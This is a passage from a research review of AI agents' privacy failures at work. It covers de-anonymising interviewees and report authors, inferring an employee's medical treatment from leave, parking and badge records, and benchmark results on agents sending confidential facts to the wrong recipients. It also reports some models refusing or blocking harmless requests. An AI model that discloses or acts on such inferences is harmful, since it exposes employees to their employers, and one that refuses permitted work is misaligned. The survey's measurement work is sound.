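Wen and Li found that a shorter instruction worked less reliably. They tested 12 model configurations on 143 interviews, each previously solved by at least one configuration. The instruction reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half the interviewees correctly.

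Withholding the name did not always protect the person. Among the responses that named nobody, 37% came from agents that had retrieved the right name, and 58% still described the person, with details such as occupation, employer and field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro named no interviewee correctly but retrieved the right name in 62% of cases. A description can identify someone to a reader who knows the people involved. If an agent told Dana's manager that the complaint came from "a senior analyst who is regularly away on Tuesdays", leaving out the name would not protect Dana.

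### Small groups and familiar colleagues

An employer's agent has far fewer people to choose from than an agent searching the internet. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by shrinking the pool of Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, their system found 55% of its targets among 89,000 candidates, 82% among 100, and 90% among ten, which is close to the size of Dana's nine-member team.

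Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web access 30 real ChatGPT conversations, with names masked, from an internal group of at most 12 users. The agent correctly named one member by combining clues about affiliation, research topic, role and dates. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad description of the user.

An employer also has a staff directory, which removes much of the difficulty Wen and Li's agents had in finding the right person. However, colleagues resemble each other. An interviewee's city and profession may rule out nearly everyone on the internet, but they rule out few people in an office where everyone lives nearby and half the staff are analysts. InferLink avoids this problem because its tables contain no near-duplicates of the shared person. Ko and colleagues left that harder case for later work.

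If data stores share a staff number, an agent can join them without identifying anyone. The experiments on identification therefore matter most for records from which the employer has removed names, such as staff surveys, exit interviews and reports of misconduct.

For some of those records, the author may not be among the candidates at all. An anonymous report of misconduct could come from a supplier or a former employee, and an agent that searches the staff directory might still name someone. InferLink can't show how often this happens because every pair of tables contains a match. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

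precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of cases in which the right person is among the candidates. In those cases, the system names the right person at rate *T* and a wrong one at rate *W*. When the right person is absent, it names somebody at rate *F*.

Suppose an agent has a *T* of 70%, a *W* of 5% and an *F* of 10%. If every report comes from current staff, 93% of the names the agent gives are correct. This falls to 82% if half the reports come from current staff, and to 42% if only one in ten does.

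A system can avoid many of these errors by naming a match only when its confidence is very high. When only one target in 10,000 had a match, Lermen and colleagues' system could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision. But the researchers set the confidence threshold after measuring the system's errors against known answers, which an employer rarely has for anonymous reports.

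The newer studies do not establish how often current models identify people unasked. Desai and colleagues asked for the author each time, and Wen and Li's main tests asked for the interviewee. Wen and Li also tried a series of steps on Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews that never mentioned identification but were still designed to identify someone. These steps produced 27 of their 43 consistent matches, while direct requests produced 42. Of these studies, only InferLink reports rates of unrequested identification, based on 60 pairs of synthetic tables and three models released in 2025.

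## Sensitive conclusions that no single record contains

Compositional leakage is the disclosure of a sensitive fact that no single source contains but several sources together support. For example, an agent could combine Dana's leave dates, parking receipts and badge times to infer, and then reveal, that Dana is probably having medical treatment. Tests of identification don't cover this case because they measure whether an agent can work out whose record it is reading, and all of these records carry Dana's name.

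Two other failures can produce the same sentence in an answer. The agent could quote a letter from occupational health that names Dana's illness. In that case one record already contains the secret, and stricter permissions on the letter would have protected it. A model could also guess that Dana is in treatment from a single message complaining to a colleague about "another long day on the drip". Lahjouji and Colaco call it inference when the deduction comes from one response, and composition when the disclosure emerges only from two or more. They consider composition the outcome least addressed by controls on individual steps.

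Identification and compositional leakage can overlap. Naming Dana as the author of the survey complaint is the kind of identification that Ko and colleagues measured. It is also compositional leakage, because it combines two sources, the survey and the leave calendar, to reach a sensitive conclusion. The treatment conclusion is only compositional leakage, because the person it concerns is already identified.

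### An old problem in database security

Database researchers worked on this problem decades before language models were used for search. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes a user who knows one set of facts, some of them perhaps from outside the database, and is not permitted to know another set. Each query adds to the first set, and security fails once the two sets overlap.

Much of the later work served armed forces and intelligence agencies, which label data by level of secrecy. *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, describes two problems. In the inference problem, users deduce something secret from data they are allowed to see. In the aggregation problem, a collection is more secret than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone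 book, which is secret as a whole although no single entry is.

Labelling collections of records produced some odd rules. At a 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby described army systems in which records were secret only when more than five were together (Burns, 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*). Some participants replied that the systems should protect the fact somebody could infer from the records, rather than the set of records. Dana's case supports them, because the harmless check for claims made on days of leave combines the same records.

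At the same workshop, Thomas Garvey proposed measuring how hard an inference is. Each assumption and reasoning step adds to the difficulty, and one could argue that a secret is safe enough if the total is high. Garvey also pointed out that users draw on knowledge the database doesn't hold. For example, Dana's manager knows that a client has an office opposite the hospital, which makes the parking receipts weaker evidence.

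None of this research covered someone in the manager's position. Ashby and colleagues note that it had studied only people without clearance for a secret, not cleared users who had no need to know it. The permission system clears the manager for all four stores, but the manager has no need to know about Dana's health.

The old remedies are also hard to reuse. In query auditing, software records a user's questions and blocks any whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a protected value. Another remedy adds small random errors to statistics. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts the comparison with databases in principle but argues that neither remedy translates directly to agents, which combine many kinds of tool output by reasoning in ordinary language. A manager can use a slightly inaccurate average, but not a leave calendar with random errors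 in its dates.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. An agent makes authorised reads of *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and a function *f* combines them into a result *r*. The problem is to determine whether *r* is authorised for the person who asked. In an agent, *f* is a neural network with no formal specification of its behaviour. The agent may also discover its sources as it goes, and the person asking may not know which ones it used. The paper calls the problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case".

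### Three conditions

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give an exact definition for agents. It involves a harmless instruction *I*, the set *O* of results that the agent's tools return, and a conclusion *S*. A case qualifies under three conditions:

1. *S* is sensitive.
2. No single result supports *S*: (*I*, {*o*}) ⊬ *S* for every *o* in *O*.
3. Some set of at least two results supports it: (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S* for some *M* within *O*.

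Here the sign ⊢ means that a language model judged that the results support *S* with high confidence, and that its verdict was audited. It does not mean that *S* has been proved, as it would in logic.

Qiao and colleagues illustrate the definition with a user who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It combines these records and tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

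Dana's treatment is a health matter, so it meets the sensitivity condition. Whether the case meets the other two conditions depends on what counts as high confidence. Suppose that one employee in 100 is having regular hospital treatment, and that such an employee is 20 times as likely as anyone else to show Dana's pattern of leave, 10 times as likely to have the parking receipts, and 5 times as likely to have the badge times. These figures are invented, and multiplying them treats the three clues as independent.

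| Records the agent has read | Odds of treatment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leave dates | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Parking receipts | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Badge times | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Leave dates and receipts | 200 to 99 | 67% |
| All three | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

At a confidence threshold of 60%, the leave dates and receipts are enough without the badge log, but a threshold of 90% requires all three. However, the clues are not independent, because a Monday visit to the client across the road would explain both the parking and the early departure. If that reduces the badge log's factor from 5 to 2, the three stores together give only 80%, and Dana's case no longer meets the definition at the 90% threshold. The manager would probably treat Dana much the same whether the guess they heard was 67% or 91% likely, so a high threshold excludes some conclusions that would still do harm.

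Qiao and colleagues define compositional tool depth as the smallest number of results that together are enough to infer the sensitive conclusion. Their tests also require that the task need something from each of those results. Dana's case does not meet this requirement, because the staffing plan needs only the leave calendar, and an agent that read nothing else would never have the other clues. In Qiao and colleagues' cases, the agent has to read every revealing record to do its job, so it can protect the person only by keeping the conclusion out of its answer.

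### How often models state the conclusion

The September 2026 version of TOP-Bench, a benchmark by Qiao and colleagues, has 1,000 synthetic cases. For each case, they chose a sensitive conclusion, split it into fragments, placed each fragment in a plausible tool result, and then wrote a harmless request that needed those results. The model being tested received the request and descriptions of six tools, and chose which to call. It then received stored results from those tools and wrote its answer. One language model judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion, and a second reviewed those judgements.

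With reasoning switched off, the six models completed 98.0% of tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leakage rates ranged only from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leakage rose with the number of sources needed.

| Sources needed | Tasks completed | Cases leaked | Cases leaked by all six models (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% | 137 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% | 192 |
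| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% | 192 |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 209 |

Conclusions scattered over five records leaked more often than those split between two. The most likely reason is that an answer reconciling five records has to repeat more of their contents, although the experiment did not test this. Leakage remained above 82% when Qiao and colleagues removed the irrelevant tools, let the models call tools one at a time, or counted only the one-third of cases whose wording revealed the least.

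Some of the cases are rather artificial. In one, the agent has to write a note confirming that two records belong to the same support workflow. One record shows that a coded marker occurred. The other explains the code and includes a warning that the explanation must not go into the note. The protected conclusion is that the person has "packet addressing signals" in a network trace. GPT-5.4 confirmed the match and left out the meaning of the code, while Qwen3-32B copied it into the note. Disregarding a written warning is a real fault, but few people would feel exposed by this disclosure. People who checked 30% of the cases by hand agreed with the scoring model's verdicts on completion and leakage 90.3% of the time. This supports the scoring but doesn't show how much anyone would mind the disclosures.

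Qiao and colleagues warn against reading their results as rates in real use. Every TOP-Bench case makes a sensitive conclusion possible, and nobody knows what share of ordinary office requests do.

### Reasoning, instructions and training

Four of the models could also write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. With reasoning switched on, their average leakage fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. The written reasoning contained the sensitive conclusion in 82.4% of cases.

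Qiao and colleagues then tried three instructions. One told the model to report only what the task needed, another to share only what suited the recipient and purpose, and a third to follow privacy law and policy. Without reasoning, none brought leakage below 86%. With reasoning, the instruction to report only what the task needed reduced leakage most, to 69.8%, though completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. The legal instruction left leakage at 73.3% and did not reduce completion.

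Training reduced leakage somewhat more than instructions did. Using a method called TOP-Align, Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 answers that completed the task safely, then on 1,800 pairs of answers in which one was safe and the other leaked, gave unnecessary details or refused too much. On 500 new cases, this training lowered leakage from 78.4% to 64.8% and task completion by just over a percentage point. The best instruction lowered leakage only to 74.0%. The new cases were built the same way as the training cases, so the gain may be smaller on records from a real office.

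### Facts divided among several agents

An employer might try to prevent these conclusions by giving each department its own agent. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this defence against someone who questions every agent. Each agent held one table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or one linking them to purchases. In one scenario, a customer called John has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and the insurance claims show no heart diagnosis. Together these facts suggest that John privately suspects heart trouble.

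The questioner was an adversary, so the experiment measured how well the agents resisted an attack, not how they handled ordinary requests. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan of whom to ask and for what, to test something close to the worst case. The tables shared identifiers, so nobody had to guess which rows belonged together. Across 119 scenarios, some combinations of records exposed a sensitive fact, and others answered a harmless question that the agents should help with.

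The agents used several defences. With plain reasoning, each agent considered the request using only its own table. With intent reasoning, it also estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. Patil and colleagues tested two kinds of voting. In self-voting, one agent judged the request several times. In peer voting, the agents showed one another their past exchanges with the questioner, and each cast a vote. In both, a single vote to block was enough to refuse the request. The results table gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, followed by the share of harmless ones in which it succeeded.

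| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Intent reasoning | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Peer voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures for plain reasoning add up to 100%, so the questioner failed as often on harmless questions as on sensitive ones. These agents were not telling the two kinds of question apart, and the 31% and 34% may be ordinary errors rather than refusals.

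Intent reasoning blocked far more, but it also led agents to treat more harmless questions as suspect. Peer voting blocked slightly less than intent reasoning and preserved more of the useful work, although Qwen3-32B did better overall with self-voting. The strictest measure requires agents to answer the harmless question and block the sensitive one in the same pair. The best result on that measure was 61.8%, from peer voting with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

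Except under plain reasoning, Patil and colleagues also told the agents which combination of facts was dangerous, information that an employer would find hard to supply. GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of sensitive scenarios with only that information and a history of past questions, without any estimate of the questioner's intent. Qwen3-32B blocked 29.8% with the same help. So a strong model may need little more than a list of dangerous combinations, but somebody has to write the list, and there are soon too many combinations to check one by one.

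Another weakness of intent reasoning is that it looks for a questioner who is collecting all the pieces. In Dana's case, the agent collects them after Dana's manager asks one innocent question about staffing, so an examination of the manager's intentions would find nothing to object to.

### Drawing a conclusion, stating it and acting on it

Patil et al. and Qiao et al. both report leakage, but they count different events. In Patil et al.'s test, the questioner makes the inference, and the agents that hold the data make none. In Qiao et al.'s TOP-Bench, the judge receives only the protected conclusion and the final answer. It might therefore count an answer as a leak if it listed Dana's leave dates next to the hospital receipts without comment, even though the agent had inferred nothing, and it would pass an agent that worked out the whole treatment schedule but did not reveal it.

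An agent's written reasoning gives only a partial view of what it concludes. In 4,000 runs with reasoning on, the conclusion appeared in both the reasoning and the answer 2,855 times and in neither 303 times. It appeared only in the reasoning in 440 runs, which a check on answers alone would miss, and only in the answer in 402 runs, which a check on the visible reasoning alone would miss.

An agent can also act on a conclusion without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a memory about an invented user and asked them to answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. The memory included records pointing to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. In one example, the assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The reply never mentions diabetes,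 but the coordinator can work it out.

To measure this, a second model read each reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. From its rate of correct guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate when the assistant's memory contained no sensitive records. They also instructed the assistants not to overshare. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model could infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3%. These rates would be lower for a single reply to an ordinary reader, such as a hotel clerk, because a case counted if any one of five replies gave the attribute away and the second model was instructed to look for sensitive information.

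Most of the memory records named the condition, so these are not strictly cases of compositional leakage. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the condition names, leaving only details such as insulin purchases. The second model's first guess from GPT-6.1 Sol's replies was then right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before the names were removed. An agent that has learned Dana's pattern might likewise mark Dana as "possibly away" on Tuesdays that Dana has not booked. The plan would not mention treatment, but the manager would wonder how the agent knew that Dana might be away.

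*MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that work with confidential company data and also search the web. Each query may look harmless, but an observer who collects the queries can reconstruct private facts from them. The six open models in its first experiments often leaked information this way, and training them only to do the task better made the leakage worse.

### Conclusions that nobody has seen

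Under the 1979 definition, security fails when a user knows something forbidden. A conclusion in an agent's working notes that no user has read yet would therefore not count as a failure.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) takes a stricter approach. It measures privacy loss as the share of a user's attributes that a model can correctly infer from everything an agent has recorded, because the record could later reach outsiders. This is a sensible way to decide what an agent should keep, but it is too broad to define a breach. Dana's leave dates and receipts supported the conclusion before the employer had an agent, so by this definition Dana would have suffered a breach the day finance filed the last receipt. The measure is better understood as one of exposure. Writing the conclusion down increases exposure because the next reader no longer has to infer it.

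People may object to a conclusion before it reaches anyone else. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The users were more curious than distressed, and were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. But they generally resisted inferences from text they had supplied only to get a task done, and some wanted inferences from a passing situation to expire. Dana's parking receipts are similar to that text, because Dana submitted them only to be repaid. The users' general tolerance is harder to apply to Dana, because they were judging a service they had chosen to use, while Dana's employer controls Dana's pay and promotion.

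The agent's answer discloses something to the manager even if anyone with access to the same records could have reached the same conclusion, because being able to find something out is different from knowing it. By Garvey's measure, the conclusion took effort to reach, because the manager would have had to notice the three-week rhythm, look up the car park's address, compare the badge times and discount the client visit. The agent's answer removes that effort, and with it the protection of practical obscurity. The disclosure is smaller if the manager was close to working it out anyway, and there is no disclosure if Dana had already told the manager or is the person asking.

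The agent could also harm Dana without disclosing anything. Suppose the manager asks it to rank the team's analysts for a six-month project, and it puts Dana last because it predicts more absences. Dana doesn't get the project, and the manager never learns about the treatment. A check for leaks would find nothing, because the answer contains only a ranking. Huang and colleagues compared replies written with and without the sensitive records. A similar test could detect this harm by running the ranking request several times with the receipts and badge log, and several times without them, to see whether Dana's rank consistently changes.

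## How often agents pass information to the wrong recipient

An agent that has found or worked out something sensitive about Dana still has to decide what to share. The manager might ask it to send the staffing plan to a director or post it in the team's channel, and neither audience needs to know why Dana will be away. Researchers have built several benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) to measure how often agents share information with people who shouldn't receive it.

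### Scoring a message

A test case begins with a sender, a recipient and a task. The researchers list the facts the task needs and the facts the recipient should not get, then put the facts from both lists where the agent will find them. The agent does the task and writes a message. A judge, usually another language model, then checks which of the listed facts the message contains.

Suppose a case based on the staffing plan lists four facts the director needs, such as the weeks when Dana is away, and four the director should not get, such as the contents of a letter about Dana's illness. A plan with three of the needed facts and one of the forbidden ones would score 75% for usefulness and 25% for leakage. Researchers report both scores because a model could easily perfect either one alone, by revealing everything or by revealing nothing. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues,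 2025) points out that the first approach protects nobody and the second makes the model useless.

The method reduces contextual integrity to two lists, so the score is only as good as the judgement that went into them.

### Messages up, down and across an organisation

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 125 workplace cases for *CI-Work*, 25 for each of five directions in which information can flow: up to a superior, down to staff, sideways to a peer, diagonally to another part of the organisation, and out to an external party. They wrote 25 outlines by hand and produced the other 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, discarding implausible ones. GPT-5.2 filled in the details, including four essential and four sensitive records for each case. The two kinds of record cover related topics, so a search tends to return both. The sensitive records include contracts, source code, personnel files and private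 messages.

GPT-5.2 also simulates the email, chat and calendar systems. When the agent searches them, GPT-5.2 generates a realistic result, such as a meeting transcript. The result may mix the sensitive fact with harmless material, and the agent has to separate the two.

Fu and colleagues use three measures:

- Conveyance is the share of essential facts that the agent's message contains.
- Leakage is the share of sensitive facts that it contains.
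- Violation is the share of cases in which the message contains at least one sensitive fact.

| Model | Conveyance | Leakage | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 6.1% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9% | 8.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.2% | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% |
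| Qwen-2.5 32B | 87.7% | 22.0% | 42.6% |
| Grok-3 | 95.0% | 26.7% | 50.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but its messages left out nearly half of the information recipients needed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the same number of violations, although GPT-4o conveyed ten percentage points more of the needed information, so an agent can sometimes be more informative without committing more violations.

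All nine models had more violations in messages to superiors than in messages to staff. The average rate was 39.6% upward, 36.0% to peers, 29.6% diagonally, 23.0% to outsiders and 21.2% downward. Fu and colleagues conclude that models have a rudimentary grasp of hierarchy and of the organisation's outer boundary. But the upward cases may have happened to be harder. Each direction had only 25 cases, all nine models faced the same ones, and the study did not send the same records both up and down. Still, the pattern is discouraging for Dana, since a manager's staffing plan often goes to a director. Grok-3, the only model for which Fu and colleagues broke leaks down by type, tended to pass personal material to superiors and peers.

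### Why leakage can fall while violations rise

Fu and colleagues also varied how many records of each kind GPT-5 received, from one to twelve. As the number grew, violations rose steadily, while both conveyance and leakage fell.

The two privacy measures can move in opposite directions because leakage is the share of sensitive records leaked, while violation is the share of cases with a leak. Suppose an agent handles 100 cases with one sensitive record each and leaks 20 of the records. Leakage and violation are both 20%. If it then handles 100 cases with twelve sensitive records each and leaks two records in each of 40 cases, it has leaked 80 of 1,200 records. Leakage falls to 6.7%, but violation doubles to 40% and the number of leaked records quadruples.

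Violation is the better measure of Dana's risk, because one sentence about hospital treatment could harm Dana however many other records the agent withheld. An office agent may also retrieve far more than twelve sensitive records, so even a low leakage rate could mean that it discloses several of them.

Fu and colleagues found that longer records made GPT-5 more useful but less private. Conveyance, leakage and violation all rose as the records went from very short to very long.

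### Demanding users and larger models

People often tell an assistant to be thorough, and Fu and colleagues tested two versions of this instruction on GPT-5. In one case, a user asks the agent to send a developer called Ethan a summary of problems with his recent code. The milder version of the instruction asks for a "thorough, concrete summary" with all relevant context. Requests like this substantially increased both leakage and violations.

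The stronger version nearly doubled the violation rate, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness because an agent that reveals the sensitive details is following instructions. In Ethan's case, it includes an instruction to mention that the user has considered delaying his promotion, that management has discussed a formal improvement plan, and that human resources has a case open about him. Perhaps the agent should object, but failing to object is different from volunteering a secret. Both versions also reduced conveyance, so users who pushed for completeness got less of what they needed.

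Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more of the essential facts but also leaked more sensitive ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models miss details in long, untidy records and so leave out some sensitive facts by accident, and that large models are also more inclined to give users what they want. Mireshghallah and colleagues found instead that violations in the Qwen-3 family fell with model size at first and then levelled off. The two results may be compatible, because their test presents each fact as a short statement that even a small model is unlikely to miss.

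More reasoning helped a little. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high slightly reduced leakage and violations and barely changed conveyance.

### Agents shared by a team

In CI-Work, one user's agent writes to one recipient. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve a whole team, where information can reach the wrong colleague before anyone sends a message. Its 265 scenarios involve decisions such as assigning work, scheduling meetings and discharging hospital patients. Every fact has one label for whether the decision requires it and another for which team members may know it. For example, it may be appropriate for human resources to know about a colleague's medical appointment, but not for someone who only wants to arrange a meeting.

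The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent sees all the information. In the other two, each user has an agent that sees only that user's information, and the agents communicate either through a coordinator or directly. All the agents in the main comparison had a strict instruction to put privacy first. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Single agent: unsuitable facts used | Single agent: correct decisions | Direct contact: unsuitable facts used | Direct contact: facts reaching wrong users | Direct contact: correct decisions |
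|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 73.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 78.5% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 43.0% | 65.6% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 51.9% |

The table omits the figure for facts that reach the wrong users through a single agent. Gupta and colleagues set that figure at 100% by definition, because everyone talks to the same agent, so it does not measure the models' behaviour.

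Dividing the information among several agents reduced the use of unsuitable facts for every model in the table, but it also reduced correct decisions, drastically for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the privacy gain came from agents sharing less of everything. In the two divided arrangements, agents either committed a violation or failed to collect a fact needed for the decision in between 79.6% and 100% of runs.

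As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Dana's treatment belongs with the facts the agent often used, because it appears to help predict absences. Assigning software tasks and scheduling meetings, the two jobs closest to writing a staffing plan, were also among the worst for privacy. GPT-6 Astra, as a single agent, used 47.5% of the unsuitable facts when assigning software tasks and 39.9% when scheduling meetings.

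Restricted facts reached the wrong recipients more often when agents had memory. Gupta and colleagues gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent private notes and access to a shared store that was open to everyone's agent. The agents collected more of the facts they needed, and they sent fewer messages because they could look things up. Under the strict privacy instruction, the share of unsuitable facts in their messages to one another fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, which an employer monitoring only the messages would have recorded as an improvement. But depending on the privacy instruction, 35.6% to 50.0% of restricted facts reached someone who should not have had them, compared with 14.9% to 28.0% without memory.

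### Private items in work messages

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested agents that work across one person's messages, calendar, to-do list, maps, shopping and code editor. These applications hold both private and professional items, and the agent has to write something for a colleague, a client or a relative. About a third of the 117 scenarios in their benchmark, AgentCIBench, are workplace status updates, and a fifth involve sharing calendar availability.

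An automated search produced the scenarios by altering ordinary requests, trying each version on three open-weight agents, and keeping the versions where the agents tended to complete the task while leaking something serious. The scenarios are therefore harder than everyday work, and Goel and Gurevych advise readers to use the results to rank agents, not to estimate how often leaks happen in practice.

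Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half the scenarios. The ranking bore little relation to ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the task required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 81.2% and leaked in only 13.7%. GPT-5.4 looked almost as careful, with leaks in 18.8%, but it had declined or deflected 41.9% of the requests. To correct for this, Goel and Gurevych divide leaks by the scenarios an agent attempted:

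leakage when attempting = leakage / (1 − refusal rate)

This gives 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.4% for GPT-5.4. Two models released after the benchmark was built, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 28.1% and 45.0% on the same measure. Their remaining errors were mostly about who was receiving the message.

Those agents received the contents of the applications as text. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the applications on screen, with a limit of 20 steps. Most runs hit the limit before producing scorable output. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of its 14 usable runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest the problem persists when agents have to find the information themselves.

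Some of the leaks are debatable. In one run, a user who was going out asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, "a quick message with the remaining" items. It sent all twelve, including reminders about a vet, a plumber and the dry-cleaning. A good human assistant would probably have left those out, but the user had not excluded them. In another run, which is harder to defend, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three of the user's staff into an update for a peer.

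### Facts stored from earlier sessions

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested assistants that remember earlier conversations, using ten invented people. Each had about 147 stored facts, and the model wrote messages on their behalf for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to a doctor. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate to share in another.

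A fact counted as violated if it appeared even once where it should not have, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. By this measure, violations ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. Of the eight models, GPT-4o also conveyed the smallest share of what recipients needed, 43.9%.

With one attempt per task, the share of facts GPT-5 had leaked rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts when it answered the same request again. A single test without a leak is therefore little evidence of how an agent will behave over a year.

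The models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. When GPT-5 explained a change in circumstances to a university's financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Other messages in the test disclosed a change in blood-pressure medication to a financial aid office and a divorce case number to a benefits coordinator in human resources.

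*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) excludes the dataset from its main experiments because many memories make sense only beside others and much of the published data has no labels. Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left some facts unlabelled because the answer was not clear. *It Takes Two* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and reports that additional training kept a small model below 5% on it, compared with about 26% without that training.

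### Whether privacy has to cost usefulness

Agents that told recipients more of what they needed also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 between conveyance and violation in CI-Work. This trade-off is not always inherent in the task. Every PiSAs scenario can be solved correctly without using an unsuitable fact, yet the arrangements with fewer violations still made fewer correct decisions.

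Privacy instructions in CI-Work similarly reduced conveyance along with violations. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, violations fell from 27.8% to 21.3% and conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. A more elaborate instruction, to consider the roles of sender and recipient and whether each record was appropriate, kept conveyance higher, at 84.9%, but violations were also slightly higher, at 22.1%.

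Goel and Gurevych got a much better result when they tested three instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without the instructions, the models leaked information in 51.7% of the scenarios they attempted and included all the required facts in 63.2% of all scenarios. The most useful instruction had the agent identify the recipient and what was appropriate for them before writing. It cut leakage to 16.2% and raised the share of scenarios with all the required facts to 86.3%.

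The difference arises partly because GPT-5 already conveyed 93% of essential facts in CI-Work, which left little room for an instruction to raise that figure. GPT-5.4 started at 44.4% in AgentCIBench, largely because it refused so often, and reached 83.8% once it had to state what it was allowed to share. The instruction probably let it answer safely where it would otherwise have refused. The AgentCIBench search had also selected scenarios in which agents failed without such instructions, and no comparable search looked for scenarios in which agents fail with them.

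Removing sensitive material after the agent had written something lost more of the needed information. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model edit each message without telling it the task. Average leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The best filter that Gupta and colleagues tried cut the use of unsuitable facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but it also cut the share of needed facts collected from 97.0% to 77.9%.

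### Why the percentages cannot be set side by side

GPT-5's violation rates of 27.8% in CI-Work and 25.1% in CIMemories measure different things. The CI-Work rate is the share of messages that contained a secret, while the CIMemories rate is the share of facts leaked at least once over about 230 messages per person. On average, each fact was off limits in about 26 tasks, or 130 messages with five attempts at each task. If each of those messages had the same independent chance of leaking the fact, a chance of about 1 in 450 would produce a 25% violation rate.

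| Study | Who receives the information | Who set the norms | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A superior, subordinate, peer or outsider | GPT-5.2, working from outlines that people wrote or supervised | Messages with at least one sensitive fact |
| Gupta and colleagues | The user making a decision, and teammates | Researchers, from official procedures; a language model for many of the access labels | Unsuitable facts used in any of three runs |
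| Goel and Gurevych | Someone the user is writing to | Researchers' examples, which a language model altered | Deliberately difficult scenarios with at least one leak |
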